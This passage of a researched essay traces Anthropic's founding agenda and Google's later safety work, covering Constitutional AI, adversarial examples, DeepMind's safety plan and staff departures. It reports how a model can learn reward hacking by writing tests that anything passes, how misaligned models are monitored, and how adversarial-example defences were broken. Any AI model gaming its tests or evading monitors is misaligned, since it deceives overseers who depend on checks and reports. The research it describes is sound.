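*μ*₁ = *p*(A) / (*p*(A) + *p*(B))

Suppose the model gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.2, with the rest spread over other tokens. Then *μ*₁ is 0.75. The reward model fits this judgement best when it also gives A a 0.75 probability of winning, which means A's predicted reward exceeds B's by log 3, or about 1.1. The assistant then learns to raise the predicted reward, as it would if people had supplied the judgements.

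A judge that reasoned in writing before choosing was usually almost certain of its answer, so the researchers limited its probabilities to between 40 and 60 per cent. At 60 per cent, the optimal difference in reward between two answers is only log 1.5, or about 0.4. This limit kept the assistant from going to extremes to satisfy a judgement that might be wrong.

People still supplied the judgements about helpfulness used in Constitutional AI training, and they wrote the principles. The researchers acknowledged that they had chosen these principles in a fairly ad hoc way. Constitutional AI addresses only whether a model complies with its constitution. Amodei later told TIME that it is useful to separate that question from whether the constitution contains the right things.

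There is also a technical difficulty. If the judge and the assistant are similar models, they may share a blind spot that no amount of extra judging will reveal, though a person who reads the answers might notice it. Predicted grades in the 2016 paper raise an earlier form of this problem, in which an easier substitute for thorough checking introduces its own errors.

### Where the ideas came from

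The table below lists seven papers that represent the main lines of Anthropic's founding agenda. The second column gives the closest earlier source of each paper's central idea.

| Anthropic paper | Idea first published | Where it developed | First author's earlier work |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) | OpenAI, 2019: learning a reward for text | OpenAI | Amanda Askell: OpenAI |
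| *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) | OpenAI, 2020: reading circuits from weights | OpenAI, from work begun at Brain | Nelson Elhage: Stripe |
| *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) | Anthropic, 2021: induction heads | Anthropic, from the same line of work | Catherine Olsson: OpenAI, then Brain |
| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* (2022) | OpenAI and DeepMind, 2017: learning from comparisons | OpenAI | Yuntao Bai: theoretical physics |
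| *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) | Facebook, 2019: paying people to provoke a chatbot | Facebook and DeepMind | Deep Ganguli: Stanford |
| *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) | OpenAI, 2020: superposition in image networks | OpenAI and Anthropic, from work begun at Brain | Nelson Elhage: Stripe |
| *Constitutional AI* (2022) | Anthropic, 2022: training on a written constitution | Anthropic | Yuntao Bai: theoretical physics |

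Four of the seven papers (57 per cent) were first published at OpenAI, two at Anthropic, one at Facebook and none at Brain. If the interpretability papers are instead credited to Brain, where Olah's programme began, Brain's share rises to three of the seven (43 per cent). Two of the five first authors had worked at OpenAI. One of them, Olsson, was also the only first author who had worked at Brain.

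These figures depend heavily on the choice of papers. Anthropic published others in the same two years, and interpretability has three rows partly because Olah's team published its results in instalments. If the four groups that Daniela Amodei described are counted instead of papers, only interpretability has a clear origin at Brain.

First authorship is also a crude measure. Olah was the senior figure on the three interpretability papers, and Kaplan on most of the work with assistants, but neither appears in the last column. The column still shows how quickly the founders brought in people from elsewhere. A physicist led two of the papers on training assistants, and an engineer from Stripe led two of the interpretability papers.

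Some of the entries are debatable. In June 2022, six months before the Constitutional AI paper, William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI described models that wrote critiques of summaries to help human judges. This is close to the first stage of Anthropic's method, except that Anthropic used the critiques to replace some human work rather than assist it.

Red teaming, in which people deliberately attack a system to find its faults, is much older than language models. Anthropic's contribution was mostly scale. It collected nearly 39,000 attacks on models of several sizes and found that models trained with human feedback became harder to attack successfully as they grew, while the others did not.

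Anthropic had its own interest in how people assigned the credit, because it was about to sell shares. iefimerida's *Πόσο πλούσιοι θα γίνουν οι 7 συνιδρυτές της Anthropic*, a Greek report on the company's S-1, says the filing describes Brown and Dario Amodei as having devised "deep reinforcement learning from human feedback" together. Both were among the 2017 paper's six authors, but Christiano was first author and three of the others worked at DeepMind, so the description is generous to Brown and Amodei.

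### The case for Google Brain

Interpretability is the best evidence that Anthropic's agenda came from Brain, because Olah worked on it at Brain, then at OpenAI, and then at Anthropic. No other part of the agenda can be traced so continuously through one person's work. The safety agenda is also linked to Brain through the paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety".

Most of the content of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" came from outside Google Brain, including its account of scalable oversight, the problem that Constitutional AI addresses most directly. The link between Brain and Anthropic's agenda is therefore weaker than it looks.

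The founders' time at Google Brain does not explain why Anthropic built large language models. Dario Amodei noticed the effect of scale at Baidu and measured it at OpenAI. Brain published the Transformer openly, so every laboratory could use it, and none of Anthropic's founders helped invent it. Four of the seven founders had never worked at Brain. Anthropic could not have existed in anything like its actual form without Kaplan's scaling laws and Daniela Amodei's management, which an account of the founding that starts at Brain has to treat as later additions.

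### The case for OpenAI

All seven founders learned to work together at OpenAI, by their own account through a series of successful projects that began with GPT-2 and continued with the scaling laws and GPT-3. One of them calls the group "the blob of people that were making things work". Daniela Amodei arrived from Stripe, found many good people who were "a little bit of a mess", and ended up managing the language team, other teams and some policy work. When the founders left, they already formed a complete research organisation, including a manager who knew how to run it.

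Anthropic's founders also brought their research methods from OpenAI, where training on human feedback, forecasting from scaling laws and reading circuits from weights had all taken shape by the end of 2020. Anthropic could start on its first papers within months because its staff had already worked through most of the early mistakes elsewhere.

Experience at OpenAI does not explain why Anthropic's founders left, since the colleagues who stayed had the same methods. In early 2022 those colleagues published InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained on human feedback, a few weeks before Anthropic published the paper on its helpful and harmless assistant. The shared methods therefore did not determine Anthropic's agenda. Amodei had also created OpenAI's safety team. He and Christiano had both arrived with an interest in safety, so Anthropic's founders had brought to OpenAI in 2016 some of what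 they took from it in 2020.

### The case for old friends

Several of the seven had known one another for years before either job. Kaplan, who spent time with Amodei in graduate school, remembers that Amodei already had a programme, called something like "Project Vannevar", for doing science in a way that served the public. Kaplan thinks it was quite similar to how the founders now see Anthropic. The New Indian Express, citing the New York Times, reports that Kaplan and Olah were the Amodeis' housemates in San Francisco before any of them worked at OpenAI, and that Dario had tutored Olah in mathematics.

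The dates support this. Olah was 19 when he met the other two, which would have been around 2011 or 2012, and Kaplan had a research post near San Francisco from 2009 to 2013. Olah joined Brain about two years after they met, so Brain cannot have introduced them, and Olah said so when one of the others asked.

Some people with good jobs elsewhere also joined because of friendships. Kaplan, who was a physics professor, said he took up AI because he had got bored and wanted to spend more time with his friends. Dario Amodei said he had never explicitly pitched the subject to Kaplan, but had kept showing him results until Kaplan accepted that AI models were very general. Kaplan then helped to recruit McCandlish, another physicist. Amodei told the Future of Life Institute that many of the group had known each other through physics, and he attributed the group's habit of trying things out on real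 systems, instead of reasoning from first principles, to the sciences.

Friendship alone does not explain Anthropic's founding, because the founders also needed something to work on. None of them could have planned in 2012 to build a company on the Transformer, which did not exist until 2017. Clark met Amodei only in 2015, and Brown seems to have joined the circle through his work. Friendship also does not explain why Christiano and Karnofsky, who were as close to the Amodeis as several of the seven founders were, did not leave with them to start the company.

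The friendships explain, as the laboratories do not, why these particular people trusted one another enough to leave together. The founders attach great importance to this trust. Daniela Amodei called it a strategic advantage, and the founder who had not wanted to leave OpenAI said he went because he trusted her and her brother.

Judging by the papers, OpenAI deserves most of the credit for the methods Anthropic started with. Brain deserves much of the credit for interpretability but fairly little for the rest. The older friendships determined who took part, and may have given the founders their wish to treat safety as an experimental science. The Concrete Problems paper already expressed that wish, and Kaplan discussed it with its authors while he was still a physicist and worked at neither laboratory.

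### Google's stake in the company

Google's connection with Anthropic is now mainly financial. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* puts Google's stake after the listing at 13.7 per cent, slightly behind Amazon's 14.7 per cent. Its stake was about 12.6 per cent before Alphabet, Google's parent company, led the private share sale that accompanied the listing, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*. A March 2026 agreement allowed Alphabet to buy up to $10 billion of stock at the public price, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO*, and Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026) reports that it bought the full amount.

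Each $1 rise in Anthropic's share price adds about $1.8 billion to the value of Google's stake, which implies that Google holds some 1.8 billion shares, slightly more than the seven founders own together. At the offer price of $83, the stake was worth roughly $150 billion. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) puts the combined value of the two companies' stakes at more than $300 billion.

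The shares Google holds in Anthropic carry no voting rights, and an agreement between the companies caps Google's stake at 14.99 per cent. Google also sells computing power to Anthropic and competes with it through its own models. None of this is evidence that Brain shaped the founding agenda. Google's investments became public in 2023, after Anthropic had published all seven papers in the table. Eric Schmidt, a former Google chief executive, invested tens of millions of dollars of his own money in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021.

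## Google's own safety research after the departures

Amodei left Google in 2016 and Olah in 2018. Nicholas Carlini, who specialises in attacking neural networks, left in 2025. Whether these departures weakened Google's safety research depends on what it is compared with. Google employs more safety researchers than it did in 2016, but it might have had more, or more original ones, if these people had stayed. It could also have fallen behind Anthropic and OpenAI while growing.

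The evidence covers staff, publications, influence on products and the ability to hire. Most of it comes from Google's own researchers, and it is much better for DeepMind than for Brain.

### Adversarial examples

After Amodei left, Brain's main safety-related subject besides interpretability was adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a network fail. Sutskever, Zaremba and Goodfellow were among the authors who described the effect in 2013, in *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks*. A year later Goodfellow and two colleagues at Google published a quick way to make such inputs:

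*x′* = *x* + *ε* · sign(∂*L*/∂*x*)

Here *x* is a picture and *L* is the network's error on the correct label. As in feature visualization, a program changes the pixels, not the weights, but here it shifts every pixel by the same tiny amount *ε* in whichever direction raises the error. GoogLeNet, the network Olah later studied, classified a photograph of a panda correctly with 57.7 per cent confidence. After shifts of 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1, too small to see, it classified the picture as a gibbon with 99.3 per cent confidence.

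An invented case shows how such small changes add up. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. Suppose a score adds them all together with weights of 0.01 or −0.01. If every number shifts by 0.007 in the worst direction, the score moves by

150,528 × 0.01 × 0.007 ≈ 10.5

If the directions are random, most of the shifts cancel out and the score typically moves by about 0.03. A network that is robust to random noise can therefore still be highly vulnerable to an attacker.

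Adversarial training, the obvious defence, adds altered pictures with their correct labels to the training data. On handwritten digits, it cut the error rate of Goodfellow's model on such pictures from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent. But a defence that stops one attack may fail against another. In 2018 Anish Athalye, David Wagner and Carlini, who joined Brain that year, examined nine recent defences and found that seven only hid the slope that attackers follow. Rounding pixel values, for example, hides the slope because a tiny change then usually has no effect on the output. The attacker can instead use the slope of a smooth approximation of the rounding. The three researchers broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partly.

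Some of Brain's researchers doubted that invisible changes to images were the right thing to study. Gilmer, Goodfellow and three colleagues pointed out in 2018 that someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over instead of subtly altering it. That September, Tom Brown and Catherine Olsson announced a contest at Brain in which defenders had to build a program that distinguished birds from bicycles. Attackers were not limited to invisible changes and could submit any picture that people agreed showed one or the other.

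This research is also relevant to the Concrete Problems paper's warning about learned rewards, because a program that maximises such a reward searches for high-scoring inputs much as an attacker does. But most of the work at Brain concerned image classifiers and ordinary security. Carlini later turned to language models, and in 2020 he, Brown, Raffel and others showed that GPT-2 could reproduce text from its training data. They checked 1,800 outputs they suspected of being copied and found that 604 were, including one person's name and contact details.

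### No long-term safety team at Brain

Brain apparently never had a team devoted to long-term safety. The clearest evidence is *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness* (2018), an 80,000 Hours career guide by a Brain engineer, evidently Olsson. She wrote that Google AI had no "AI Safety" team, though some of its researchers worked on robustness, security, interpretability and learning from human feedback. She also listed two teams at DeepMind, one for AGI safety and another for robustness and for proving that networks behave as intended.

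Having no safety team suited the way Brain worked. Google said on its website that Brain's members set their own research agenda. A researcher who cared about safety could study it without asking for a department, but nobody had to continue the work after that person left. According to ACS's *Why AI needs diversity*, Jeff Dean told a Reddit audience that he did not worry about an "AI apocalypse" but was concerned about "AI safety and policy".

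Interpretability research continued at Google after Olah left. Kim stayed and continued her research on concepts, and Carter finished the activation atlases before moving to OpenAI. But Google seems to have published little on circuits between the atlases in 2019 and DeepMind's studies of language models in 2023.

### DeepMind takes up the 2016 problems

DeepMind has had an AGI safety team since 2016, so the team was not created to replace anyone who left Brain. It did more work than Brain on the Concrete Problems agenda.

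In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), Jan Leike and seven colleagues at DeepMind turned four of the five problems, and several others, into small games on a grid. In each game, the program learned from a visible reward, while a hidden score measured how well it did what the designers wanted. In one, a boat earned reward for crossing arrows on a circular course, but it could earn plenty by going back and forth over the same arrow without making progress around the course. The researchers tried two standard learning programs, and neither solved the games satisfactorily.

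Krakovna, who had welcomed the Concrete Problems paper as a research agenda from Google Brain, also joined DeepMind. In 2018 she and her colleagues proposed a better penalty for side effects. Instead of counting changes, it counts the situations that a robot has made unreachable:

*d* = (situations it could have reached after standing still, but now can't) / (all situations)

In the earlier example, a robot had to deliver a box and a vase stood in the way. If the box has two possible places and the vase is either whole or broken, there are four situations. Moving the box adds no penalty, because the robot can push it back. Breaking the vase makes two of the four situations unreachable, so *d* is 0.5. The detour still scores 4 points, and the straight route scores 6 − 0.5*λ*. Any *λ* above 4 makes the robot go round the vase, and however large *λ* gets, the robot still delivers the box. Under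 the older penalty, *λ* had to be between 2 and 4. The drawback is that nobody can list every situation in a real office.

In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question so that a less capable judge can decide. Irving then moved to DeepMind, where debate became a large part of the safety research. The early experiments were disappointing. Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024), in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, report that weak judges did no better with a debate than without one unless the debaters had information the judge lacked. Even then, showing the judge that information worked much better. The researchers thought the arguments were good but the judging was poor.

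### The organisation after the merger

After the April 2023 merger, Hassabis led the combined laboratory, and Dean became chief scientist of Google DeepMind and Google Research. DeepMind's two alignment teams grew into the AGI Safety and Alignment Team, which works on the most severe risks from AI. By 2024 the team was part of a larger organisation led by Anca Dragan. That organisation also trained the then-current Gemini models to behave safely and studied how to align AI with people whose values differ.

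Shah and colleagues put the team's growth at 39 per cent in 2023 and 37 per cent in the first part of 2024. Together these make

1.39 × 1.37 ≈ 1.9

so the team had nearly doubled. In the discussion under the forum version of *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, the person who had calculated the growth said that any figure between 30 and 50 people was defensible, depending on whom one counted. On that basis, it had between 16 and 26 members at the start of 2023. This excludes people who work on the safety of present products. How many came from Brain is unknown.

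The team set out its plan in April 2025 in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a 145-page paper. None of its 30 authors had co-written the Concrete Problems paper. At least one, Alex Irpan, came from Brain, where he had worked on robotics.

The 2025 paper divides the risks from AGI into four kinds.

| Risk | Meaning | Treatment in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A person uses the system to do harm | Main subject |
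| Misalignment | The system knowingly does something its developer did not intend | Main subject |
| Mistakes | The system does harm without realising it | Left mostly to ordinary safety engineering |
| Structural risks | Harm arises from many people and systems acting together | Left to other work |

The plan for preventing misuse is to test models for dangerous abilities, then keep attackers from stealing the models or getting help from them. To prevent harm from misalignment, researchers first try to train a model to have the right goals, partly by using AI to help people judge its work. In case that training fails, they also monitor the model and restrict what it can access, as a company would guard against an untrustworthy employee.

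Much of the 2016 agenda would now fall under the category of mistakes, such as a robot breaking a vase because it does not know that people mind. Google DeepMind has therefore moved away from part of the Concrete Problems list for much the same reason that Olah gave up on it.

Reward hacking survived the change. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, describe a method called MONA, which removes the incentive for cheating that takes several steps. Suppose a model first writes tests for a program and then writes the program, and earns a reward if the program passes. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives the first step credit for the second, so the model learns to write tests that anything would pass. With MONA, later results never count towards earlier steps. An overseer instead judges how useful each step looks:

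*ordinary credit for step 1* = *r*₁ + *r*₂

*MONA credit for step 1* = *r*₁ + *approval*

As an invented example, suppose *r*₁ is 0. Easy tests lead to a final reward of 1, while thorough tests lead to an average of 0.6 because the program sometimes fails them. Ordinary training therefore favours the easy tests. If the overseer gives an approval score of 0.2 to easy tests and 0.8 to thorough ones, MONA favours the thorough tests. The drawback is that the model can't learn a good long-term strategy if the overseer doesn't recognise its value.

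### Publications

Shah (2025), in *AGI Safety and Alignment Google DeepMind is hiring*, estimated that Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei's Anthropic had published similar numbers of papers on AGI safety in 2023 and 2024, and that OpenAI had published fewer. He thought Anthropic's safety team was substantially larger, which would make his team more productive per person. He called this comparison a "very dumb baseline", since it ignores quality and unpublished work. He was also writing to recruit people. Even so, the count makes a collapse in Google's safety research unlikely.

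Google DeepMind also supports research outside the company. In the year before that post, about ten members of Shah's team supervised around 50 outside researchers, who produced about 25 papers. This work benefits the field, but a count of the company's own papers could omit it, or include it even though outside researchers did most of it.

Shah listed six things he hoped the team would do by the end of 2025, and guessed it would manage four or five. By July 2026 it had published the overall plan, tests of whether models can act stealthily, and several studies of the written reasoning that models produce before they answer. Safeguards based on Gemini's internal activations were in use. The team had not published the experiments that were supposed to show debate beating good alternatives on a realistic task.

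The work on written reasoning may have had the most influence. Many researchers had concluded that such reasoning was useless for safety because it did not always reflect how a model reached its answer. Shah's team argued that this mismatch occurs mostly on easy tasks, which a model can do without writing anything down. On a hard task, the model has to write out its reasoning, so a monitor that reads it has a chance of detecting a harmful plan. Shah and Farquhar believe this argument changed opinion across the industry, but they are judging their own influence, and researchers at several other organisations made the same case.

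### Influence on Gemini

Google's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024, sets out which dangerous abilities the company tests for and how it should respond to them. Shah's team led the work on it and had to persuade many other parts of Google to accept it. Shah and colleagues accepted the criticism that the first version contained no commitments, but replied that Google had run the tests on Gemini 1.5.

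More recently, Shah's team helped build probes into Gemini to detect misuse, after finding that these simple classifiers outperformed the team's sparse autoencoders. The team has also worked with Google's security staff to monitor AI agents that employees use inside the company.

In *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, Farquhar and Shah admit that focusing on future systems probably made the team late to start useful work on present ones. Shah told Wiblin in 2026 that it was now harder to get obvious improvements into Gemini than to come up with ideas, because any change to Gemini can have unexpected effects elsewhere.

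Google has also released models before publishing its safety findings. In March 2025 it released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public, about three weeks before it published the document describing the model's safety tests. Shah's team may have finished its tests before the release, but outsiders had no way to check.

### Independent ratings

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) ranks Google DeepMind third of nine companies, behind Anthropic and OpenAI. Seven outside experts graded the companies on evidence collected up to 3 June 2026.

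| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| Current harms | B− | C | C |
| Safety frameworks | B− | C+ | C |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C− |
| Information sharing | B+ | B− | B− |
| Overall score (A = 4.0) | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 |

Google DeepMind fell behind OpenAI in the July 2025 safety review (Hardin, 2025, *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review*). It has stayed third since, well ahead of Meta, which scored 1.32 in 2026.

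These grades are weak evidence about safety research. Only two of the 37 indicators deal directly with it, one for a company's own technical safety work and one for its support of outside researchers. Others concern military contracts, watermarks and whistleblower protection. The largest gap between Anthropic and Google DeepMind is in governance, and it would probably exist even if Olah had never left Google. The panel also commented that nobody outside Google can tell which internal body could stop a release over executives' objections. That comment is more relevant than the grades because it suggests that good research may have no reliable way to affect decisions.

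### The dismissals of Gebru and Mitchell

Google also lost researchers in AI ethics. Margaret Mitchell founded its Ethical AI team and led it with Timnit Gebru. In 2020 the two wrote a paper with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and others on the dangers of very large language models. They discussed the energy such models use, the prejudices in text collected from the web, and how easily readers mistake fluent text for understanding.

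Google told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names. She asked for an explanation and set conditions for staying. In December 2020 Google said it had accepted her resignation, while Gebru said it had fired her. Dean wrote that the paper ignored too much relevant research. Mitchell then searched her own work email for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Google fired Mitchell in February 2021 for moving files out of the company. The paper appeared the next month as *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*.

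Neither Gebru nor Mitchell went to OpenAI or Anthropic. Gebru founded a research institute, and Mitchell joined Hugging Face, which distributes open AI models. They studied the harm that existing systems do to particular groups of people, a subject Amodei and Olah had explicitly set aside in 2016. Counting their dismissals with the departures for Anthropic would exaggerate the loss to accident research and obscure how much Google lost in ethics research.

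The two subjects are somewhat related. The forum post *Google's Ethical AI team and AI Safety* argues that an ethics team with enough technical skill and influence would be more likely than any other part of a company to impose a safety plan on its engineers. It puts the chance at 80 per cent or more, compared with about 30 per cent for any other team. These figures are guesses, but Google did lose two people who were willing to object in public.

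### Leike, Nanda and Carlini

DeepMind lost safety researchers too. Jan Leike, who never worked at Brain, spent about four years at DeepMind and helped develop learning from human preferences. He joined OpenAI in early 2021, as Anthropic's founders were leaving it, and moved to Anthropic in May 2024 after complaining that OpenAI was putting products ahead of safety.

Neel Nanda went the other way. He left Anthropic in 2022 and, after some independent research, joined DeepMind.

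Carlini's departure is the best documented. In *Career Update* (Carlini, 2025), he describes Brain as a dream job when he joined in 2018 and by far the best place for open research. After the merger, he came to think that DeepMind's leaders did not support his kind of security research. Getting papers approved had become considerably harder over several years, and he says he had published only by forcing them through regardless of the rules. He praised his colleagues and immediate managers. He joined Anthropic in March 2025 for what he said would be a year, and according to Willison (2026), he was still working with the company in 2026.

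A month before Carlini left, Shah wrote that people greatly overstated the harm done by Google DeepMind's bureaucracy. He said it sometimes blocked things for silly reasons, but his team could appeal to senior managers and work on something else in the meantime. Both men had an interest in the accounts they gave, since Shah was hiring and Carlini was explaining a move to a competitor. They may still both be right, because Carlini looks for flaws in systems that companies are selling, where his results can embarrass an employer immediately, while Shah's team mostly studies systems that do not exist yet.

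Several senior people have left since. Dave Orr, one of the team's four leaders in early 2025, is now head of safeguards at Anthropic. In June 2026 John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize with Hassabis for predicting the shapes of proteins, announced he was going to Anthropic. The Next Web's *Nobel laureate John Jumper is leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic* reports that Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the Transformer, had left for OpenAI a day earlier. Neither Jumper nor Shazeer was a safety researcher, so their moves suggest that Google has trouble keeping prominent staff in general.

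Evidence on recruitment is less clear. Shah said in 2025 that a shortage of people held his team back far more than a shortage of computers. In 2026 Google DeepMind was hiring fewer safety researchers than Anthropic or OpenAI, but that could reflect its budget as easily as a lack of good applicants.

### Was Google weakened?

The argument that Google lost something it could not replace is most convincing for interpretability. After Olah left, nobody at Brain continued his programme in the same form, and two close collaborators followed him. When DeepMind later built up this research, it relied on a leader trained at Anthropic and a method that Anthropic had done much to popularise. Google's Frontier Safety Framework also followed similar policies at Anthropic and OpenAI. In both cases, Google adopted ideas that its former employees had helped develop elsewhere.

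The argument is weaker for Amodei. He spent less than a year at Brain, had no safety team there, and later, at OpenAI, developed his plan to combine scaling with safety. His departure did not end an existing programme at Google, although he was a talented researcher who might have built one there.

DeepMind is the best evidence against claims that safety research declined across Google. Its safety team existed before Amodei left, worked on more of his research problems than Brain did, and nearly doubled in size between the start of 2023 and the middle of 2024. It has also done more than follow Anthropic. Its negative results on sparse autoencoders changed the direction of its own research and probably influenced other groups. In 2025 it added misalignment to its safety framework, which it says no other company had done. Google could also hire Nanda and read everything Olah's team published,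 so it did not permanently lose the ideas when the researchers left.

The departures may still have weakened Google's safety research. DeepMind would probably have built a safety team anyway, and Google might then have had Olah's group as well. A larger total amount of safety research can hide the loss of a particular line of work, as seems to have happened with circuits for about four years.

A third view is that the people who left achieved more outside than Google would have allowed. The best evidence is Gebru's paper and Carlini's complaint, which both involved Google's control over research that might reflect badly on its products. Google would also probably not have let a safety group decide when to release a language model, as Anthropic's founders could at their own company. But Google had let Olah publish freely for four years, and the restrictions Carlini described came later. They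 suggest what might have happened to Olah at Google in 2023, but they do not explain why he left in 2018.

Timing is the most useful evidence for choosing between these views. The gap in circuits research began after Olah left, as one would expect if he was hard to replace, but DeepMind's growth shows that the gap did not spread to safety research overall. Carlini's account supports the third view for security research after the merger, but it does not show whether Amodei could have pursued his plans at Brain in 2016.

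Better evidence would include yearly counts of safety researchers at Brain and DeepMind since 2015, the papers that Google's reviewers delayed or rejected, and the job offers that candidates turned down. Even current staff numbers are hard to get. When the Future of Life Institute asked companies how many technical staff worked on safety research, OpenAI and Anthropic named teams without giving numbers, and Google DeepMind appears to have left the answer blank.
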